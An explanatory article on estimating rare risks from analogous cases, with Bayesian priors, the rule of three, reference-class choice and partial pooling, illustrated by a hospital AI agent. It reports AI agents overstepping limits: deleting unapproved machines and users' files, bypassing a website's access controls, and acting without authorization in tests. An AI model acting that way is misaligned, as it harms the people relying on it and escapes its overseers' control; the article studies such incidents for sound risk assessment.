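# Using evidence from analogous cases to estimate risks that have no record of their own

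## Estimating a risk that has never been observed

Estimation from analogous cases means judging how likely an event is from the record of similar events, when the event itself has little or no record. Most risk estimates begin with a count. For example, an insurer divides the number of house fires last year by the number of houses it insures. For a new drug, a very rare disease or a new kind of machine, there may be nothing to count, but a regulator or a company still has to decide what to do. Health economists, statisticians and forecasters have each developed methods for this situation, and people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence have begun to use them.

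### An agent that exceeds its task

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out computer tasks by itself. The agent is asked to clear out some unused machines, and it has broad permissions, including permission to delete data and shut down servers. It goes beyond the task and destroys systems that nobody told it to touch, causing severe harm, which here means deaths or the long failure of an essential service. How likely is this each time a new agent takes on a job?

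Milder events of the same kind have happened. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal case at OpenAI in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The coding agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their processes and deleted the workspaces. eWeek also reported that the investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on a Mac after giving the model full access to it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said there had been "a handful" of such deletions and traced them to a mishandled directory setting. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a more serious loss.

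By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models ignoring instructions or acting without authorization (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Anyone counting failures during such a delay would record the unnoticed ones as successes.

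AI agents often overstep their authorization in tests. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases into 286 test tasks and ran four models on them, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of runs. The tests deliberately put pressure on the agents and left the forbidden action possible, so this figure doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. It is even less useful as an estimate of how often they cause severe harm, because many of the acts were trivial, such as reacting to the user's own post without permission, and any estimate for severe harm has to start from a count of zero.

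### Beliefs before and after the data

Bayesian statistics can estimate the rate of an event that has never been observed because it expresses uncertainty about the rate as a probability distribution. The prior is this distribution before seeing the data, and it assigns a plausibility to each possible rate, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each possible rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each rate, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data.

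Suppose the agent completes 20 test runs without a destructive action. The probability of that clean record is about 12% if the agent's true rate is 1 in 10 runs, and about 98% if it is 1 in 1,000. Someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by eight to one. But rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million both make a clean record almost certain, so the 20 runs should barely change that person's view of which of those two is more likely.

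When choosing a prior, it helps to separate direct evidence from indirect evidence. Direct evidence comes from observing the risk, population or system that the decision is about. Indirect evidence comes from observing cases that differ from it in at least one relevant respect. For medicine, *Classifying information-sharing methods* (Nikolaidis, Woods and colleagues, 2021) lists the standard respects as the patients, the treatment, the comparison treatment, the outcome and the design of the study. For the hospital's agent, the records of an earlier model and of human administrators with the same permissions are both indirect evidence. Strictly, a laboratory test of the new agent is indirect too, because a copy of a network is not the live network, though people usually ignore this difference when they calculate with test results.

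Nikolaidis and colleagues found that assessors of medical treatments mostly either treat indirect evidence as if it were direct, which is called lumping, or ignore it, which is called splitting. NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the National Health Service in England and Wales, has lumped adult studies together with sparse evidence on children, and has applied results for one genetic type of hepatitis C to another. To use invented numbers for the agent, suppose an older model took a destructive action in 6 of 200 test runs and its successor did so in none of 20. Lumping gives 6 in 220, or 2.7%, but most of those runs come from a model the hospital will not be using. Splitting gives 0 in 20 and discards 200 runs of a closely related model.

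### What a clean record proves

Reports on real models include zeros of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports a 0.0% rate of destructive actions in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, compared with 2.9% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate for disrupting a service was also 0.0%, but it rose to 0.3% when the testers added a policy on when to ask for approval, which was meant to make the model safer. OpenAI wrote that a failure rate of zero on a different test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

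If the 20 clean runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a destructive action, the probability of seeing no destructive action in any of them is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14%. This is the 95% upper bound on *p*. At any higher rate, 20 clean runs would occur less than one time in twenty, but the record doesn't rule out any lower rate.

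For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the equation reduces to *np* = 3 and the bound to 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives 15% for 20 runs, which is slightly too high. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, and stated it for samples larger than 30. By the same rule, a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean runs, and a bound of 1 in a million requires about three million.

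Anyone who needs a probability for the next run, rather than an upper bound, needs a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers rates from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret Beta(*a*, *b*) as equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. Real trials add to these imaginary ones, so after *r* events in *n* trials the posterior is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). Its mean, which is also the probability of the event on the next trial, is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

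The estimate named after Pierre-Simon Laplace sets *a* = *b* = 1, which treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand. With no events in 20 trials, it gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. Another standard default, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and gives 0.5/21, or about 2.4%. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*), which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error and gives 2%.

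| Method | No events in 20 trials | No events in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Quigley and colleagues, 2/(5*n*) | 2.0% | 0.020% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, mean | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) prior, mean | 4.5% | 0.050% |
| 95% upper bound | 13.9% | 0.15% |

### Why the prior dominates

When *r* is zero, the numerator of the formula is just *a*, which comes entirely from the prior. If the agent had failed in 5 of its 20 runs, Laplace's prior would give 27% and Beta(0.5, 0.5) would give 26%, a gap that would change few decisions. With no failures, the first estimate is almost double the second. More clean runs lower both estimates without showing which was right, and after 2,000 of them the first is still double the second.

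The default priors are also hard to believe. Any symmetric prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, and nobody would install an agent they thought had an even chance of wrecking the network on most of its jobs. Winkler and colleagues varied the symmetric prior from Beta(1, 1) towards Beta(0, 0), a range of priors that are all supposed to contain almost no information. After 20 clean trials, the posterior's 95% upper bound on the rate ranged from 13.3% down to almost zero.

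Reporting the upper bound as a cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues had a personal reason to distrust the practice. Casey, the newborn daughter of co-author Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that upper bound as the rate gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. A prior that drew on medical experts gave a false-positive rate of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% chance of the disorder, almost three times as high. Quigley and colleagues warn of a related problem when a hospital compares the upper bound for a new procedure with the average for an old one. The hospital will tend to find the new procedure unproven, however well it has gone.

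Winkler and colleagues prefer to put everything known into the prior, and what is known about a new thing is mostly knowledge of something similar. Their example is a new contrast dye, which radiologists use in taking images. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk. Suppose the analyst expects the new dye to behave roughly like the old one, with a mean risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The prior that fits these judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96), equivalent to 28 imaginary patients. Adding the 167 real patients lowers the mean to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. This limit is far lower than the one from the rule of three, but it depends on the dyes being similar. If the new dye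 acts on the body in a quite different way, the analyst has no grounds for the prior or the reassuring result.

In the same calculation for the AI agent, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of analogue, the past case that stands in for the missing record. One analyst uses the older model's 3% failure rate but counts it as worth 20 runs instead of 200, because the models differ. This gives a prior of Beta(0.6, 19.4) and, after 20 clean runs, an estimate of 0.6/40, or 1.5%. A second analyst uses human administrators as the analogue, with an invented failure rate of 0.1% and the same weight, and gets 0.02/40, or 0.05%. The clean runs halve both estimates, so the analysts still differ by a factor of 30. But evidence can bear on whether the agent is more like its predecessor or a human administrator in a way that it cannot bear on the choice between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5).

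### Three fields that work from thin evidence

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal evaluation of a treatment's benefits and costs to decide whether a health system should pay for it. Money spent on one treatment is not available for another, so assessors ask whether the benefit is worth the health that other patients forgo. Ideally, they would have randomized trials that compare the treatment with the right alternative in the right patients, but rare diseases often have too few patients for such a trial. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* (2023), by employees of the research company Cytel, reports that assessors often instead get single-arm trials, which have no comparison group, and basket trials, which bring together patients whose different cancers share a mutation.

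Bayesian hierarchical statistics deals with many related groups, such as schools, hospitals or the tumour types in a basket trial, that have only a few observations each. Separate estimates for each group would vary by chance because the samples are small, while a single estimate for all of them would hide real differences. A hierarchical model finds a compromise by estimating how much the groups differ. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* cautions that when there are very few groups, the data give little information about how much they differ, so the analyst has to rely on assumptions.

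Reference-class forecasting came out of psychology and the planning of large projects. People who forecast from the details of their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed starting instead from how similar projects had turned out, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, turned the idea into a working procedure. Forecasters often have plenty of indirect evidence about a new railway, in the final costs and completion dates of finished railways, roads and bridges, but they may have no direct evidence because nobody has built it yet. The forecast then depends on which past projects count as similar. Any project belongs to many classes with different records, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

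## Choosing the analogues

### One event, many classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (first edition 1866), the logician John Venn illustrated the reference class problem with an imaginary patient. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen who move to Madeira are harmed by the move, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) improve there. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both records are accurate and he belongs to both groups, so his doctor's advice depends on which record the doctor looks up.

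In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. If nobody has counted them, the rule doesn't settle which larger group to use, Englishmen in Madeira or consumptives in Madeira, because neither group lies inside the other. The narrowest class for a new AI agent is the agent itself, with its 20 test runs. The next wider class could be agents from the same company, agents that work on hospital networks, or any software with administrator rights.

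*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) separates a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemic one. The metaphysical version concerns whether Smith has a single true probability of recovering. Anyone who defines probability as frequency within a class seems forced to say that he has many, one for each class. The epistemic version concerns which class a person should use to make a decision. Hájek's answer to the metaphysical version is to treat every probability as conditional on a description. There may be no unconditional probability that Smith lives to 61, but there can be a probability that he does given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. This leaves the epistemic version unresolved, because Smith's doctor still has to choose which description to act on.

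Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which is a way of describing the case plus a rule for turning that description into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably they described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors could have used different categories, or the same categories with a different table, and no hidden true number would make one of them right. On this account the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Höltgen says people should choose the method they expect to be calibrated on the events they care about. A method is calibrated if its predictions add up to the number of events that occur, so if it gives each of 50 events a 10%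 chance, five of them happen.

This deals with the metaphysical version of the problem, but the hospital group still faces most of the epistemic one. Checking calibration requires a run of predictions with known results, and Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few predictions about grave events. Good calibration in the past would still give some reason to trust the method on a single case. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) similarly concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. A developer whose agents complete millions of jobs could check the calibration of its forecasts for deleted files, but not for deaths.

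Widening the class also involves a trade-off, because adding cases makes the frequency steadier but the added cases resemble the target less and less. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, compared ways of choosing the class using records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, they collected past firms that were similar on one measure and used the spread of those firms' later growth as the forecast. They then checked where the firm's actual growth fell within that spread. If the classes are good, a tenth of firms should land in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, another tenth in the next, and so on.

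Grouping firms by industry, which is common practice, gave the worst results for forecasts of one, three and five years, though not for ten. The best classes matched firms on how their operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) had changed over the past few years. Class size made little difference. But a class containing every firm might also do well on this test, just as a weather forecaster who gave the average chance of rain every day would be calibrated without helping anyone tell which days were likely to be wet. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust industry as a measure of similarity, but weaker evidence that margins identify the firms that are alike.

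### Rules for admitting a past case

Medical statisticians have long had to decide which past cases to exclude. A trial compares patients on a new treatment with controls, who receive the standard treatment or a placebo. Reusing controls from an earlier trial means recruiting fewer new ones, and in 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set six conditions for doing so. The earlier controls must have received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one as the new controls. They must come from a recent study with the same entry requirements, and the investigators must have evaluated treatment in the same way. Important patient characteristics, such as age and stage of disease, should have a similar distribution in the two groups. The same organization must have run the earlier study, with largely the same investigators. Finally, there must be no other reason to expect the two groups'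 results to differ.

*The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* points out that Pocock wrote these conditions for a trial that also has new, randomized controls. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration sometimes cite them in other situations. Past data rarely meet the six conditions exactly, so *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) replaces these pass-or-fail tests with questions about how much two studies differ. Depending on the answers, an analyst may pool the data (which is seldom justified), adjust statistically for the differences, or give up on a numerical comparison.

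They try this out on cetuximab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. Its main trial compared the drug alone with the drug plus chemotherapy, so it could not show how either compared with standard care. Other researchers later reviewed the notes of 66 patients who had received standard care at the trial's three largest centres. Hatswell and colleagues consider this a good attempt, but the three centres may not have been typical of the trial's 11, and the researchers did not publish the patients' characteristics. They also recorded only survival, so nobody could compare how often tumours responded to treatment, the trial's main outcome.

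Pocock's requirement that the earlier study be recent guards against changes that are easy to miss. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* lists several, including better supportive care and "stage migration". When scanners improve, doctors find small secondary tumours in patients they would once have classed as having early cancer. These patients now count as advanced cases, and because they are healthier than the average patient in that group, its survival rate rises even if nobody lives longer. With AI, better detection can instead make the newer record look worse. A company that improves its monitoring will record more small oversteps by its new agents than by its old ones, even if the agents behave identically.

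*Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) objects more broadly that using historical controls almost assumes the analyst already knows everything that determines how patients respond. An analyst can match only on known factors, and researchers keep finding new ones. Randomization also balances unknown factors, on average, but nobody can randomly assign patients to the past or the present. The objection applies to any use of analogues, and is one reason to give even a past case that looks like a perfect match less weight than a direct observation.

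Medical reviewers search for differences systematically with the checklist PICOS, which stands for population, intervention, comparator, outcome and study design. The checklist is easy to apply to the AI agent. The population is the networks where the agent works, and the intervention is the agent with its permissions. The comparator is whoever would otherwise do the job, probably a human administrator. The outcome is whatever counts as severe harm, and the study design is how the record came about, for example through laboratory tests, customer complaints or news stories. Study design is easy to forget, but it explains much of the difference between the 19.2% rate of unauthorized actions in deliberately tempting tests and the "handful" of deletions that OpenAI acknowledged.

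A difference on the checklist may or may not matter, and medicine has developed methods for some kinds of difference more than others. Of the 89 methodological papers that Nikolaidis and colleagues reviewed, 42 dealt with sharing information between different outcomes and only eight with sharing it between different populations. Children are the most familiar example of a different population, because trials in children are hard to run. The International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, covers this case in its guideline E11A (2024). A company that wants to rely on adult data has to argue both that the disease is similar in children and that children will respond similarly to the drug. The disease can be similar when the response is not, for example if a child has the same infection as an adult but a liver too immature to convert the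 drug into its active form. The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree and calls for more new data from children when the differences or doubts are larger.

The same two-part argument is useful for the hospital's agent. Similarity of disease here means that a human administrator can face the same situation as the agent, with a vague instruction, three missing machines and permission to delete others. Whether the administrator and the agent would then do the same thing needs its own evidence.

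### Shared causes and surface likeness

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided any analogy into three parts, using the comparison between a gas and a box of moving billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties the two are known to share, such as motion and collision. The negative analogy consists of those known to differ, such as colour. The neutral analogy consists of those not yet known to be shared or different, and predictions come from these. For the agent and a human administrator, the positive analogy includes broad permissions and ambiguous requests. The negative analogy includes the administrator's risk of losing a job or going to prison, and the possibility that a thousand copies of the agent share one flaw. How often the agent will stop and ask before an irreversible step is part of the neutral analogy until somebody measures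 it.

Hesse thought that shared properties, however many there are, support a good prediction only if they are causally connected to the property being predicted. Nothing essential to that connection may fall in the negative analogy (the known differences between the cases). A frequency observed in one setting applies in another only if whatever produces it is also present there. Two contrast dyes might have the same colour and come in the same sort of bottle, but neither similarity bears on how dangerous they are.

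People comparing two cases judge similarity mainly by shared structure, but when they search their memory for a case, they tend to recall ones that resemble the new case on the surface. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) built a computer model to explain this mismatch. Because of this tendency, an AI agent makes people think of chatbots and robots. They are less likely to think of a pharmacist who misreads a prescription and has the authority to fill it, though that accident is closer in structure to one an AI agent might cause.

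Which causes matter also depends on the question. Falkenhainer (1990) gives the example of an icicle, which resembles a knife to someone planning a murder and an ice cube to someone packing a cool box. Similarly, an old AI model that deletes the wrong folder is a good analogue for how an agent comes to exceed its instructions, but a poor one for how a hospital copes when its network goes down.

Appeals to causal differences can be abused, because every new case differs from every old one in some mechanism. *The Outside View's Domain*, an online dialogue, presents both sides. One speaker objects that Kahneman generalized over cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while the opponent generalizes across processes with "different internal mechanisms". The opponent replies that this is just another special reason for exempting a favoured case from the record. Both have a point. A difference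 in mechanism is a better reason to drop an analogue if the person raising it can say whether it should raise or lower the rate, and would have raised it whether the recorded rate was high or low.

### Collecting cases before judging them

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (working paper 2004, final version 2007), Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports their view and stop looking. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's approval of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The agency relied on Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable port, though critics observed that the port had not operated long enough to prove safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

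Green and Armstrong's procedure has five steps. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target, then recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible without yet considering how similar they are. The experts then write down the similarities and differences, rate each analogy from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. Finally, the administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy. Green and Armstrong use a rule rather than the experts' own forecasts because they assume that experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably. In forecasts of eight real conflicts, the procedure was right more often than unaided experts.

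*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) starts from a whole reference class instead of the few analogies that a decision maker already knows. Its "similarity-based forecasting" combines a reference class with ratings of how closely each member resembles the target. In the McKinsey interview *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo described using it to predict a film's box-office revenue from a poster and a line or two of description, with ratings of the film's similarity to 40 others. The simplest forecast of this kind is a weighted average, Σ*sᵢyᵢ* / Σ*sᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the similarity of case *i* to the target and *yᵢ* is its outcome. Suppose three films have similarity ratings of 8, 5 and 2 and earned $100 million, $40 million and $20 million. The forecast is 1,040/15, or about $69 million, compared with a plain average of about $53 million.

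Theising and colleagues criticize earlier work of both kinds because people still choose the similar cases subjectively, and the cases that come to mind most easily can dominate. Another weakness of asking experts to rate analogies from memory is that they already know how each one ended. An expert who expects a strike can easily judge the disputes that led to strikes to be the most similar.

Choosing an analogue after seeing the records can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the agent has ten possible analogues, each with a true failure rate of 2% and a record of 100 jobs. Each has a 13% chance of having no failures on record (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 76% (1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)¹⁰). An analyst who looks at the records first can therefore usually find an analogue that has never failed and then argue that it is the best match. An analyst who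 wants an alarming figure can instead argue for the one with the most failures. Trading favoured reference classes in this way is called "reference class tennis".

The available cases can already be a skewed selection before the analyst chooses among them. Accidents become well known because they were serious, so a collection built from news stories contains many failures and no count of the days without one. Trials can instead leave out bad outcomes. Hatswell and colleagues give the example of a study that requires patients to wait for an earlier treatment to leave the body before they enter. Anyone who dies during the wait is missing from the results, so the group looks healthier than it was.

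The usual protection is to write the inclusion criteria first. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* (2024) recommends that researchers list the variables they need and define who is eligible before they screen any registry of past patients. For the AI agent, that would mean deciding which systems, permissions and period count before anyone looks up a failure rate. This is harder when the analyst already knows the famous accidents, but one person can still choose the cases while another, who has not seen the failure rates, scores their similarity.

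### Four analogues for the agent

Imagine that a software engineer and a patient-safety officer at the hospital group have to rank four analogues: earlier AI models, accidents with industrial automation, failures of automated trading, and human insiders (staff who misuse or mishandle their access). They rate each from 0 to 10 on how closely it matches their own case in four respects: cause (how harm starts), exposure (what the system can reach and how often it acts), safeguards (the approvals, limits and backups that can stop a mistake from becoming a disaster), and outcome (the kind of harm recorded). The ratings they agree on, invented for this example, are below.

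| Analogue | Cause | Exposure | Safeguards | Outcome | Engineer's score | Safety officer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI models | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Industrial automation accidents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Automated trading failures | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Human insiders | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Earlier models are a close match in cause because the deletions at OpenAI were a small version of what the hospital fears, but a poor match in outcome because the usual loss was some files. Industrial accidents are a closer match in outcome because their records include deaths. Their causes differ, though, because a robot arm that strikes a worker is typically repeating a programmed movement and has no instruction to misread.

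Trading failures involve software that has authority to act and does so faster than people can intervene. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. But that failure began with a faulty installation, and it caused financial losses rather than deaths. Human insiders often have the same permissions as the agent, on the same network and with the same backups, so they rate highly for exposure and safeguards.

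The engineer is mainly concerned with how an overstep begins, and gives cause 50% of the weight, exposure 20%, safeguards 20% and outcome 10%. The safety officer is more concerned with what happens to patients afterwards, and gives cause 10%, exposure 20%, safeguards 30% and outcome 40%. Both sets of weights are defensible, and the two agree on every rating in the table, but earlier AI models come first on the engineer's list and last on the safety officer's.

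They could easily disagree about the ratings too. "Human insiders" includes employees who sabotage a network out of resentment and employees who misread a request because they are tired. If the engineer decides that only careless insiders are relevant and raises their rating for cause from 4 to 7, the insiders' score becomes 7.3, just above that of earlier AI models. This matters because swapping these two analogues changed the earlier estimate by a factor of 30.

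Another flaw in adding up ratings is that a strong match on one aspect can make up for a complete mismatch on another. Pocock requires all his conditions to hold, so on a strict reading none of the four would qualify. Even the agent's immediate predecessor would fail, because it is a different model. Hesse's condition on causes would rule out most industrial accidents as evidence about oversteps, however similar their outcomes. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an online essay, recommends using several reference classes and weighting them by relevance. This avoids relying on a single class, but the engineer and the safety officer would still disagree about the weights.

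People who disagree about whether to compare a hospital's AI agent with earlier AI models or with human insiders may make more progress by noticing that they are answering different questions. The chance of severe harm on a job is the chance that the agent oversteps in a dangerous way, multiplied by the chance that such an overstep leads to severe harm. Earlier AI models share most of the causes that determine how likely an overstep is. Insiders share more of the causes that determine how likely it is to lead to severe harm, since a deleted patient database does the same damage whoever deleted it. An engineer who thinks the hospital's record of administrators' mistakes is useless for estimating the first probability can therefore still use it to estimate the second.

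## How partial pooling combines similar cases

Partial pooling is a way to decide how much the chosen analogues should change the estimate. It estimates each case partly from its own data and partly from the group's, a compromise between treating all the cases as one and estimating each separately. The balance depends on how precise the case's own data are and how much the cases differ from each other.

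### Two kinds of variation

The standard version is the normal hierarchical model, which has two levels. At the first level, each case has a true value, θᵢ, and an estimate of it, *yᵢ*. The estimate misses the true value by chance, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error, *sᵢ*. At the second level, the true values themselves vary around a group mean, μ, with a standard deviation of τ, the between-case spread:

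*yᵢ* ~ N(θᵢ, *sᵢ*²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here N(*a*, *b*) is a bell curve with mean *a* and variance *b*. Failure rates cannot fall below zero and may differ by factors of thousands, so their logarithms are easier to work with. On the base-10 scale, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is −3, and a τ of 1 means a typical case's rate is about ten times higher or lower than the group's centre.

Suppose for now that somebody has told us μ and τ. We then have two guesses at the true value for a single case. Its own estimate *y* misses by about *s*, and the group mean μ misses by about τ. A weighted average of them, *wy* + (1 − *w*)μ, has an expected squared error of *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²τ², because the two misses are independent. This is smallest when its derivative, 2*ws*² − 2(1 − *w*)τ², equals zero, so the best weight on the case's own data is

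*w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

If *s* and τ are equal, each guess gets half the weight. If τ is zero, the cases are identical and the formula reduces to lumping. As τ grows, *w* approaches one and the formula approaches splitting. The expected squared error of the compromise is *ws*², which is always smaller than *s*², the expected squared error of the case's own estimate. Statisticians call the pull towards the group mean shrinkage.

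Partial pooling shrinks estimates more for cases with poor data. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used blood tests from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador to estimate how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in each city. The city with the highest observed figure had 29% more infections than expected for its residents' ages, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second city had 21% more, with a standard error of only 4 points. Partial pooling gave the first city's own data 12% of the weight, which lowered its estimate to 3.5%. It gave the second city's data 90%, which lowered its estimate only to 19%, so the second city then ranked above the first.

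### Stein's paradox and the baseball players

Suppose you want to estimate three or more quantities, each from its own noisy measurement. In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein proved that some method has a lower expected total squared error than the obvious one of using each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity, whatever the true values are. Many of his colleagues found this hard to accept. Stein and his student Willard James later gave a simple formula that achieves the lower error by shrinking all the measurements towards a common point. The result is called Stein's paradox because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated.

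The size of the gain does depend on how alike they are. With *k* quantities, each measured with a standard error of 1, separate estimates have an expected total squared error of *k*. For the James–Stein formula, with shrinkage towards a point μ chosen in advance, the expected total is no more than

*k* − (*k* − 2)²/(*k* − 2 + Σ(θᵢ − μ)²).

If all the true values equal μ, the total is 2, which for 18 quantities is a ninth of the total from separate estimates. The guaranteed gain shrinks towards zero as the true values scatter further from μ, so pooling unrelated quantities is safe by this measure but has almost no benefit.

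Few people used the method at first. John Tukey, a leading statistician, said at a 1972 meeting that such methods would not reduce error by more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris responded by predicting the batting averages (hits divided by attempts) of 18 major league players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. Over 45 attempts, luck alone moves a typical player's average up or down by about .066. Efron and Morris estimated that true ability varied about half as much as luck did, so they gave each player's own record 21% of the weight and the average of all 18 players the other 79%.

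| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Max Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The shrunken estimates were closer for 15 of the 18 players. On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, the total squared error fell 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01.

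Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Stein's result applies to the group's total error, and the expected squared error for one member can rise. In a group of 18, it can reach 4.6 times the error of that member's separate estimate. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, illustrate the problem with success rates for heart surgery at ten New York hospitals. Shrinkage cut the estimated total error by more than half, but they doubt that administrators would accept a larger error at one hospital in exchange for smaller errors at others. A hospital group that wants to know about one new agent is in a similar position, since it gains nothing from better estimates of other people's agents.

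Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move from the player's own record. A mild limit raised Clemente's estimate to .334, close to the truth, and lowered the total error a little further. But it made Munson's estimate worse, at .233, because he had been unlucky in his first 45 attempts and his estimate needed the full shrinkage. No one could tell from the early averages alone which of the two was exceptional and which was unlucky.

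### Exchangeability

Baseball fans could have predicted that pooling would underestimate Clemente, because he had been an outstanding hitter for years. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose, as a hard test. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls this the "Clemente problem", in which the records of less talented players have too much influence on the estimate for a player known to be unusual.

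The exchangeability assumption fails for Clemente. Cases are exchangeable if nothing known in advance indicates which of them will have higher or lower true values. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the true values θ₁, …, θₖ stays the same however one reshuffles the labels (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009, *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*). The true values may differ a great deal, as long as a person who saw only the names of the cases would have no reason to bet on one over another.

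Exchangeability is a judgement about what the analyst knows, so it does not require the cases to be a random sample from a larger population. Higgins and colleagues count this as an advantage in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, because researchers design each study in the light of earlier ones. It is also an advantage for analogues of AI systems, since earlier AI models and hospital administrators are not a random sample either. But the engineer and the safety officer know of differences between these cases, for example that an AI agent can attempt far more actions in an hour than a person can. If they expect this to raise the agent's failure rate, the agent and the person are not exchangeable.

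A known difference need not rule out pooling. The analyst can add a covariate, a measured feature that helps to predict the true value. The second level of the model becomes

θᵢ ~ N(β₀ + β₁*xᵢ*, τ²),

where *xᵢ* might be 1 if an agent can delete data without approval and 0 if it cannot. Each case now shrinks towards the prediction for cases with its own permissions. The analyst only has to judge that the cases are exchangeable once permissions have been allowed for, which Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability. The new τ measures the differences that permissions do not explain.

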